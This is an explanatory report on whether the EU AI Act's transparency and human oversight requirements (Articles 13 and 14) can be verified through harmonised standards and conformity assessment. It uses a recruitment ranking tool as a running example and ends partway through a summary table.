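# Whether transparency and human oversight standards can be verified in conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

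## What the EU AI Act requires and how compliance is checked

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements increase with the risk a system poses. It bans a few practices, requires little or nothing of most systems, and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. Two of these requirements are that the organisation using a high-risk system must be able to make sense of its output, and that a person must be able to oversee the system while it runs. Before selling a system, the developer must show that it meets both. European standards bodies are now writing technical standards meant to turn the two requirements into points that a developer or an outside assessor can check, but it is far from clear how much of either requirement can be checked.

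The rules respond to a concern described on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system has treated someone unfairly, for example in hiring.

### High-risk systems and the people around them

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams, judging creditworthiness, identifying people remotely by their faces or recruiting staff. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is either a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of one, and that product must also pass a third-party assessment.

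The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and the employer that buys the tool is a deployer. An employer that builds a tool for its own hiring is both.

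The overseer is the person within the deployer whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system, though the Act has no single term for this person. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The Act does not specify how much competence is necessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this duty unchanged but relaxed a related one on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must now support the development of that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

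Conformity assessment checks, before sale, whether a system meets the legal requirements. Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Among the uses in Annex III, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of recruitment tools do the assessment themselves, a procedure called internal control.

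### A recruiter and a ranked list

For example, an employer may use a system to rank four hundred applications for one post. The system scores each application against the job description and puts the applicants in order. The recruiter who works from this list and decides whom to invite is the overseer.

The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives worked examples of which systems count as high-risk, includes a tool much like this one. It turns CVs and past hiring data into scores, rankings and labels such as "high fit" for recruiters, who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could downgrade or exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. Software that only schedules interviews or files CVs in a searchable database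 is not classed as high-risk because it does not influence who gets selected.

So the recruiter's power to overrule the software does not exempt the software from the law. In another example on the same page, a system runs background checks on applicants and human review is "formally part of the process", yet the system's output heavily influences who advances. In another, a ride-hailing platform has human oversight of drivers' pay on paper, but the algorithm alone sets the pay and appeals rarely change anything. These examples show that the Commission expects some organisations to have a human overseer but very little actual oversight, though they are illustrations and not evidence of how common the problem is.

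### Article 13: transparency and instructions for use

Under the first paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use, which tell deployers what the system is for and how to use it properly. These instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers".

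The article then lists what the instructions must contain. Besides the provider's contact details, the main entries are these:

- the system's intended purpose, and the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, with the metrics for accuracy and any known circumstances that could change those levels;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
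- the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical aids for interpreting the output;
- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance, the hardware and maintenance it needs, its expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

Several further entries are conditional, and they are the ones a recruiter would want most. The provider must describe the system's means of explaining its output, and give information for interpreting that output, only "where applicable". It must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". For a recruitment tool under internal control, the provider is the first to judge whether those conditions hold. The duty in the first paragraph has no such condition, so a provider that omits the explanatory material as not applicable must still supply a system whose output the deployer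 can interpret.

Anyone can check whether a set of instructions gives an accuracy figure, but whether the instructions are comprehensible depends on the reader. Article 13 describes the reader only as a deployer, which may be a multinational with a data science team or a thirty-person firm with one HR employee.

### Article 14: human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a provider could foresee that a busy recruiter might invite the top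 ten candidates without reading their files, even if the instructions say to open every file.

Oversight measures come in two forms, and the provider may use either or both. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a display that shows the grounds for each score or a control that restores an applicant whom the software has screened out. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The article does not forbid a provider from relying wholly on measures that the deployer must carry out after the sale.

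The article goes on to name five abilities. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. The recruiter should notice if the software starts to sink every applicant with a career break.
- to remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act mentions in particular systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which is the recruiter's situation exactly.
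- to "correctly interpret" the output. A score of 82 might mean that an applicant resembles people the firm has hired before, or that the applicant would probably do the job well, and these are different claims.
- to decide not to use the system in a given case, or to disregard, override or reverse what it has produced.
- to intervene in its operation or stop it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

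An assessor can test an override function and a stop button by using them, because both are parts of the software. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind in a person whom the provider has probably never met. Correct interpretation of the output depends on both the screen and the recruiter using it, and no one can tell from the design how much each matters.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. This two-person minimum is the only quantity the article specifies, and there is no equivalent for recruitment.

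### What would prove that the recruiter can oversee the system?

The Act itself does not set a measure for transparency or human oversight. Article 3 defines some seventy terms, but neither "transparency" nor "human oversight" is among them. Articles 13 and 14 do not specify the share of errors an overseer should catch or the minimum time per decision.

Suppose the software wrongly ranks a strong applicant 300th. To show that a recruiter can correct this, a provider could point to the button that moves an applicant up the list, the page in the instructions that warns of such mistakes, or the records of a design process that considered recruiters and their habits. It could also run a trial in which recruiters use the system with some applicants deliberately misranked, and count how many they find. A recruiter might have the button, the warning and a carefully designed system and still invite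 the top ten every time. The trial comes closer to testing whether recruiters can "effectively" oversee the system, but someone has to choose the recruiters and the mistakes, and decide what score is good enough.

This is harder because conformity assessment takes place before sale. The Act defines the assessment as a demonstration that a system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. The deployer's duty to choose a competent overseer is in Section 3. A finding of conformity therefore covers the system, its documentation and the provider's proposed measures, but not which recruiter will use the tool, what training that recruiter has had, or how many applications are waiting.

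Once the system is in use, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the authorities and the provider or distributor. Employers must also tell applicants that they are subject to such a system. Applicants may then complain, but a complaint does little to show whether anyone was overseeing the ranking.

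### Where things stand in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The EU said it delayed the requirements because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The regulation did not change the wording of either article.

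Sources give different dates for the regulation's adoption. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, but the legislative record gives later dates. A footnote in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) also records that the Council adopted the act on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

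The amendments also affect which systems must comply with Articles 13 and 14. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without a conformity assessment, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and machinery safety law is to take over the relevant requirements. For products that remain under Annex I, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, where sectoral law already protects people at least as well.

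The standards are even later. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, for them in May 2023, and the European Parliament timeline lists two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The standards matter because a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers, once the Official Journal cites that standard.

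Logging, transparency and human oversight used to share a single draft, and the Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), still describes it that way. There are now three, with "prEN" marking each as a draft European standard:

- prEN 18229-1, on logging, went to enquiry, the round of formal comment by national standards bodies, on 28 May 2026, according to the record for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Among other things it requires logging that lets deployers monitor a system's operation.
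- prEN 18229-2, on transparency, has no public stage in the listing for CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Luxembourg's standards authorities placed it among the drafts under development in July 2026, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).
- prEN 18229-3, on human oversight, came out as a German draft on 7 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, gives 7 October as the end of public comment. A separate DIN entry dates the start of the project to 29 May 2026, one day after the logging part went to enquiry.

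All three address the organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. None is specific to a sector, so the same text on oversight will have to cover the recruiter's ranked list, exam scoring and credit decisions. All three can still change. The CEN record lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging part, which would leave providers of recruitment tools about six months to work with it before the law applies to them.

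## How following a standard leads to presumed compliance with the law

A provider does not have to follow a harmonised standard and may show in any way it likes that its system meets Articles 13 and 14. But following a cited standard gives it a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the Act. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof, since the company no longer has to prove that it complies. They regard harmonised standards as voluntary in theory but close to obligatory in practice, because other routes take longer and cost more. For the maker of a recruitment tool, the wording of the standard on human oversight could matter more than the wording of Article 14.

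### Who writes the standard

The process starts when the European Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). The Commission revised its AI request in 2025, once the Act was law, and the new version covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

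CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, research institutes and public bodies or are self-employed. Seven Commission officials attend meetings as observers, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the content matches the legislation. JTC 21 therefore initially decides whether a clause on oversight contains a performance requirement, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch, or only a process requirement.

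The Commission still has some influence at this stage. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, as a way to meet Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It concluded that the standard and the Act differ in their aims and in what they mean by "risk".

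Outsiders see little of this work. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies, and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

### Public enquiry and the vote that can be skipped

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment. Normally the committee then revises the draft and the national members hold a formal vote on the result.

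In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the late AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, meant to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would give final comments on each draft before the enquiry. If the enquiry is positive, the organisations can publish without a formal vote. The committee then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version, which it is to start straight after publication.

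The faster procedure could matter a good deal for human oversight. If a national body commented that a clause should require a trial with real users, but the enquiry as a whole came out positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the clause unchanged and leave the comment for the second edition. If the Official Journal cited the first edition in the meantime, providers could rely on the weaker clause, and only the Commission's review could still prevent this.

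### The Commission's review

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, requires the Commission to review standards, and the Court of Justice of the EU reinforced this duty in 2016 in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*. As Gornet and Maxwell explain, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The Commission accepts that the judgment makes it responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and for checking final drafts before it cites them. It has since written guidance for the officials who do the checking. It also moved citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

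The Commission's own staff, mainly in its AI Office, assess whether an AI standard gives the level of protection the law demands and fulfils the Commission's request. The Commission can hire outside consultants for this work, but it is not using them for the AI standards.

In a second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as applying only once the Official Journal has cited a standard, because an uncited standard has no legal effects. On that reading, the public gains a right to see the text only after the enquiry has closed and it is too late to comment.

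Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. It also argued that large technology companies dominate the drafting. The Commission answered on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). It responded to the claim of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire from a task group within JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is not enough to settle whether industry dominates, because an independent expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients. The campaign group had asked for consultants to name their clients.

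The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case (1974/2025/MIK) on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her finding that standards go through "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She also found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more. However, she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open and suggested several ways to do so. Her office's news release two days after the decision, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put this request in its headline.

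The Ombudsman's decision is good evidence that the Commission's review is more than a formality, but weak evidence of how the Commission will assess a clause on human oversight. The Ombudsman examined the Commission's conduct, and only one AI Act standard had been cited in the Official Journal at the time of her decision.

### Citation, and the one standard that has it

A harmonised standard, however good, gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards organisations could in theory adopt a standard that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". By publishing the reference, the Commission formally recognises that the standard does what it is meant to do.

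One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been cited in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

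The European Parliament timeline gives October as the month EN 18286 was published, but that was when it was cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already reported on 30 July that the standard was out. On 23 July, BSI, the British national standards body, credited the standard with "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The standard provided no such presumption until it was cited, so a company that relied on the announcement would have been almost three months early.

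CEN does not seem to have used the shortcut for EN 18286. Its catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

### Annex ZA and the reach of the presumption

The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard shows these in Annex ZA, a table that matches clauses of the standard to articles of the law. In the draft of EN 18286, the annex's title refers to the essential requirements "aimed to be covered". The wording is fair because the committee proposes the coverage, and the Commission decides whether to accept it when it cites the standard.

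The draft calls Annex ZA both "informative" and an integral part of the document. These labels are compatible because an informative annex contains no requirements for the user. A provider complies with the standard's clauses and uses Annex ZA to find out which legal requirements those clauses cover.

For example, the table in an oversight standard might match one clause to the duty to let overseers "correctly interpret" the output but have no entry for automation bias. A provider that followed every clause would still have to show in some other way that its system enables recruiters to remain aware of automation bias. A missing entry is easy to spot, but a gap is harder to notice when the table has an entry for automation bias and the matching clause covers only part of the problem, for example by requiring a warning in the instructions for use.

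If a clause in a standard makes another document indispensable (a "normative reference"), a provider must also comply with that document to gain the presumption of conformity. The draft of EN 18286 contains no normative references, so a provider could satisfy it without consulting the standard on human oversight.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists human oversight among the subjects EN 18286 addresses, and BSI's publicity for the standard also mentions it. But the stated scope of EN 18286 is the provider's quality management system. A company could have an excellent system and still sell a tool for ranking job candidates that no recruiter can oversee.

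### When a clause requires only a process

Suppose the finished standard on human oversight contained this clause, invented for illustration: the provider shall identify situations in which overseers may rely too much on the output, choose countermeasures, and record both. The maker of the ranking tool holds two workshops. Its staff note that busy recruiters may invite the top ten applicants without reading any files. They add a banner that reads "Please review all candidates carefully" and file the minutes.

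The provider has done what the clause requires. If Annex ZA matches the clause to the part of Article 14 on automation bias, and the standard is cited in the Official Journal without restriction, the system is presumed to meet that part of Article 14. No one in this process has checked whether the banner changes what recruiters do. Even if a later trial found that recruiters with the banner missed just as many misranked applicants as recruiters without it, the provider would still have conformed to the clause.

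So where a clause in a standard requires only a process, a provider that carries out the process is presumed to comply with the law, whatever the result. This inference can be challenged in several ways.

Article 40 limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements a standard covers, so a lawyer could argue with some force that a process clause does not create a presumption of compliance with a requirement of effectiveness. But providers and authorities will look to Annex ZA and the citation to see what a standard covers. If these refer to Article 14 without qualification, the lawyer's argument is an objection to the citation, and a provider has no reason to raise it in its conformity assessment.

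Another reply is that Article 14 does not demand results. It requires a design that people "can" effectively oversee, not that any particular recruiter catch any particular mistake. This is correct, but whether recruiters can oversee a given tool depends on the tool and the people who use it, and a provider can follow a sensible design process and still produce a tool they cannot oversee.

It is also possible that no such clause will be approved. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests that show compliance objectively, and a committee could write a process that includes a result, which would in effect be a performance requirement. For instance, it could require the provider to keep revising the display until overseers in a trial find a set share of errors.

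CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". For quality management, this loses very little, because the law itself requires the provider to have certain processes. Process clauses become a problem when the law requires the product to meet a condition but the standard describes an activity of the company.

Gornet and Maxwell argue more broadly that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a judge to decide. The EU developed harmonised standards for product safety, and Regulation 1025/2012 mentions health, safety and environmental protection but not fundamental rights. They think standards can still encourage good practice. Their argument is convincing for questions such as whether a ranking unlawfully discriminates, but less so for human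 oversight, which is at least partly an empirical question. A trial can measure whether recruiters notice a strong applicant ranked 300th, and a standard could require such a trial.

### Rebuttal, risk and objection

The presumption is rebuttable, as Smith notes, so an authority can still show that a system fails to meet the law, but the evidence is hard to find. An authority might obtain logs from twenty employers and find that recruiters almost never opened a file ranked below tenth. The provider could answer that the employers had chosen or trained their recruiters badly, which is the deployer's responsibility. If the standard had an acceptance criterion, the authority could repeat the provider's test and compare the scores. With a process clause, it would have to devise and defend its own test. The presumption is therefore harder to rebut under a process clause, even though it rests on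 less evidence there.

Article 82 gives authorities a way around this problem. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It does not have to disprove conformity. If the ranking tool pushed women with career breaks down the list, the authority could require the provider to remove the risk even if the provider had followed every clause of the standard. But the authority can act only after the system is on sale and somebody has noticed the harm. Its action also leaves the standard unchanged, so another provider can follow the same clause and make the same mistake.

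A member state or the European Parliament can challenge the standard's legal effect by making a formal objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, arguing that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission, which cited the standard in the first place, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction could, for example, remove the presumption for the clause on automation bias and keep it for the rest of the standard. A rejected applicant or a trade union cannot use this procedure directly and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

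These rules may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses a Commission proposal to replace the current regulation with a new one.

### If there is no cited standard in time

EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. The human oversight draft came out in Germany in August 2026, so at the same speed it would be cited around August 2027, about four months before Article 14 applies to recruitment tools. The record of the AI standards so far gives little reason to be confident that this schedule will hold.

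Without a cited standard, a provider can use an international standard, an uncited European one or its own internal specifications, but according to Smith it must explain in its quality management documentation how these meet the requirements of the law. This is more work, and for some biometric systems the lack of a cited standard also affects whether the provider can do the assessment itself. One advantage for real oversight is that the provider must provide other evidence instead of relying on a clause in a standard. A trial with recruiters would be a strong candidate, though the provider could still submit well-organised documentation instead.

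Article 41 also allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it issues itself and that give the same presumption as a cited standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, but guidance gives no presumption of conformity. It would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards inadequate. If it adopted them, it would control the technical content and could set a performance requirement for human oversight even if the experts in JTC 21 had been unable to agree on one.

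## When a requirement can be tested

A standard supporting Article 14 could require the maker of the ranking tool to add a button, hold a workshop, print a warning, or show that recruiters catch a set share of errors. An assessor could check any of these, but a pass would mean something different for each requirement.

### Four kinds of requirement

A performance requirement sets a result that the provider must achieve, by any means it chooses. For example, recruiters who use the tool might have to find at least seven out of ten deliberately misranked applicants. A design requirement calls for a particular feature, such as a control that moves an applicant up the list. A process requirement calls for an activity, such as identifying the situations in which recruiters may rely too much on the ranking. An information requirement calls for the provider to tell the deployer something, usually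 in the instructions for use.

A process requirement can look like a performance requirement if it involves a test. For example, "The provider shall carry out a trial with representative users" is a process requirement, because a provider that ran the trial would comply even if every recruiter in it failed.

An assessor who finds that a system meets design, process or information requirements must still make a further assumption to conclude that oversight is effective, for example that recruiters will press the stop button. Such assumptions are sometimes reasonable. Testing design requirements is also a good way to find systems that people cannot oversee, because nobody can stop a system if its stop button does not work.

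### The parts of a test

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from JTC 21, takes its basic terms from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", and it can be detailed or general. An assessor can therefore in principle assess a requirement as general as "effectively overseen", but a test needs a more detailed one.

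A testable requirement needs an object, the thing being tested. The technical report allows this to be a product, process, design, person or combination of these. For the ranking tool, the object could be the software alone, the software with its instructions, or both together with a recruiter. Only a test that includes a recruiter can show whether recruiters find mistakes.

A test also needs a procedure. One example is a seeded-error test, in which known errors are placed among the system's outputs. Forty recruiters might each review a hundred applications, ten of them misranked, in the time they would normally have.

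The test could measure the share of misranked applicants that each recruiter finds. It would also have to count the correctly ranked applicants whom the recruiter wrongly moves, because a recruiter who distrusts every ranking would find every misranked applicant.

The acceptance criterion separates a pass from a fail, and the tester must set it before the test. The same product can pass one criterion and fail a similar one. If half the recruiters find all ten and the other half find only four, the product meets "seven out of ten on average" but not "at least 70% of recruiters find seven or more".

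Finally, a test should be reproducible, so that another laboratory following the same procedure gets a similar result. This is harder with people than with software. Suppose exactly 70% of all recruiters would find seven or more. A laboratory that tests forty recruiters chosen at random will usually get a figure between 56% and 84%, so two laboratories could easily disagree about whether the tool passes. Narrowing the range to roughly 65% to 75% takes about four hundred recruiters. A standard could instead keep the sample small and require a result far enough above 70% that chance is an unlikely explanation.

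### Testing, inspection and audit

ISO/IEC 17000 defines several words that assessors use for checking. Testing means determining a characteristic of an object by following a procedure. Inspection means examining an object and deciding whether it conforms, if necessary by professional judgement when the requirement is general. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating it against the requirements, which in practice often involves reading a company's records and interviewing its staff.

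Verification confirms that a claim is true, for example that a provider ran the trial it reports. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended use is plausible, for example that the tool would suit recruiters in small firms. Software engineers instead use "verification" to mean checking that a system was built to its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that it meets users' needs. A "validation report" in a provider's file could therefore be evidence of validation in either sense.

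Conformity assessment involves separate skills, and CEN-CENELEC match each to its own standard for the organisations that offer it: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, 17020 for inspection, 17021-1 for certifying management systems, and 17029 for verification and validation. Accreditation to certify management systems therefore does not show that an organisation can run a trial with recruiters.

The same technical report contains the best argument for assessing processes. Under the EU's old medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to have a full quality assurance system, because nobody can test software exhaustively. Assessors therefore looked at how the company developed the software and monitored it after sale. The argument is convincing for rare faults that a test could easily miss. It is less convincing for human oversight, because a trial can show that most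 recruiters simply invite the top ten candidates even if it doesn't cover every possible application. But any trial contains only the kinds of error its designers thought of, so a sensible standard would also require a good process for choosing them.

### The Commission's checklist

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it would judge the finished AI standards against a checklist it had agreed with CEN-CENELEC for outside consultants. Three of the criteria bear directly on human oversight:

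- Criterion 1.2.14 calls for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Criterion 1.2.17 calls for tests that are reproducible and appropriate, so that they can show compliance with the law in an objectively verifiable manner.
- Criterion 1.2.18 calls for requirements on the product's design and properties, and rules out requirements on an economic operator's competence or resources.

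*Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, CEN-CENELEC's instructions to drafting committees, allows a standard to include only requirements that someone can verify, and bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent", and Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. The committee cannot copy either phrase into a standard as a requirement, so it has to replace each with something an assessor can check.

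The rule that every requirement must be verifiable could lead the committee to set a threshold, but it could just as well lead it to require paperwork. "The provider shall document the oversight measures" is verifiable, and it is much easier for a committee to agree on than the share of misranked applicants a recruiter should find. The rule therefore does not ensure that assessors verify what the law is about.

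The European Commission's guidance for its officials, *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), lists defects that should count against a standard. One is that "only an assessment method is provided, but not the result to be achieved". Another is that following a clause does not guarantee compliance with the legal requirement it is meant to cover. A clause that only required providers to run a user trial would have the first defect and probably the second.

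Officials assess each legal requirement separately, and a single "no" should normally prevent the standard from being cited. In justified cases, the Commission can still cite the standard with a notice that removes the presumption of conformity for that requirement. Under the guidance, officials may also apply "appropriate tolerance" and need sufficient rather than absolute certainty.

The Commission had already applied the checklist in its February 2025 review of the drafts. It did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had the wrong level of detail ("granularity"), or whether they were too vague or too detailed. Either would be a problem for oversight, because a vague clause lets each provider decide what is good enough, while a very detailed one might suit a system that produces a ranked list but make no sense for one that scores exams.

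### When the result depends on the person

Criterion 1.2.18 makes sense for most products. A standard for saws, for example, covers the blade guard but not the carpenter's qualifications. But whether a recruiter notices a strong applicant ranked 300th depends heavily on the recruiter's experience and the time available for each file. The checklist rules out a clause requiring overseers to have two years' experience, or employers to allow three minutes per application, because it would put a requirement on the deployer's competence or resources. Yet such a clause might improve oversight more than any change to the screen.

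One way around the difficulty is to make the person part of the test conditions. Under standards for child-resistant packaging, a panel of children tries to open the package, and the result counts as a property of the package even though it depends on the children. An oversight standard could likewise specify a trial in which recruiters with a stated level of experience have a stated time to review each file. The requirement would then apply to the tool, which would have to allow recruiters to find a given share of the errors under these conditions.

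Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, offers some legal support for this. According to Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, providers must give due consideration to the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer, and to the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system. A provider therefore already has to form a view of who the recruiter is. To run a test, it would have to write that view down and choose participants who match it.

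The test's weakness is that a provider who chooses the conditions could pass easily by giving its recruiters half an hour per file. The standard could discourage this by requiring the instructions for use, which deployers must follow, to state the test conditions as conditions of proper use. Few employers would buy a ranking tool that required them to spend thirty minutes on every application, so the provider would have a commercial reason to test under realistic conditions.

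Even then, a pass would hold only under the stated conditions, and not for an employer that gives its recruiter thirty seconds per file.

### What the Commission asked for

The standardisation request should settle how demanding the oversight standard has to be, but it mostly does not. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, lists transparency and human oversight separately among its ten subjects for standards. A recital describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", which in this field means that they specify the required results and leave the design open. But recitals explain a legal act without imposing duties, and this one is about fair competition between companies.

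The binding part is looser, with an annex that allows specifications to be "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". It requires methods for verification, validation and testing, along with objectively verifiable criteria, only "where applicable". A committee that wanted a human oversight clause that covered only process could cite both phrases. It would have a fair case, because under the 2016 guidance officials should judge a standard partly against the terms of the request.

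The sections on transparency and human oversight are two sentences each and require only that the specifications "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 13 or Article 14. The section on accuracy is much more specific. In it, the Commission asks for standards that require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels, and, where justified, for metrics for particular kinds of system. It could have asked for measures of oversight in the same way.

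There may once have been a plan to include specific requirements for human oversight. The general part of the annex refers to specific requirements in the sections on human oversight and accuracy, but the oversight section contains none. That reference may be left over from the 2023 request.

The request also requires the committee to reflect the "state of the art", defined as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. Members who oppose a performance requirement could argue that trials of overseers are still experimental. Supporters could reply that products have long been tested with ordinary users, even if testing overseers of AI systems is fairly new.

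The request is stricter about gaps. If a standard covers a legal requirement only partly or not at all, its annex on legal coverage must list what is missing. If a standard dealt with automation bias by requiring a warning, and the committee or the Commission considered that partial coverage, the annex would have to list the gap. The request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the publication date CEN gives for the logging standard, so the Commission may have to extend it.

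Scientists at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, had set out higher expectations in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. They accept that no standard can prescribe oversight measures for every system, but they expect the standard to lead to "verifiable outcomes" and to define the criteria for testing whether the measures work, "involving natural persons as required". For transparency, they want requirements that make the information understandable for its intended audience. The brief gives its authors' views and is not binding, but the Commission says it can ask the JRC for help when reviewing the standards.

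### Articles 13 and 14, element by element

The table sorts the main elements of the two articles by the kind of requirement the law's wording calls for. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and the committee may turn an element into a different kind of requirement when it writes a clause.

| Element | Kind | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 13** | | |
| Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Performance | Trial in which recruiters explain what a score means and decide how far to rely on it |
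| Instructions are complete and correct | Information | Comparison with the legal list and the provider's own records |
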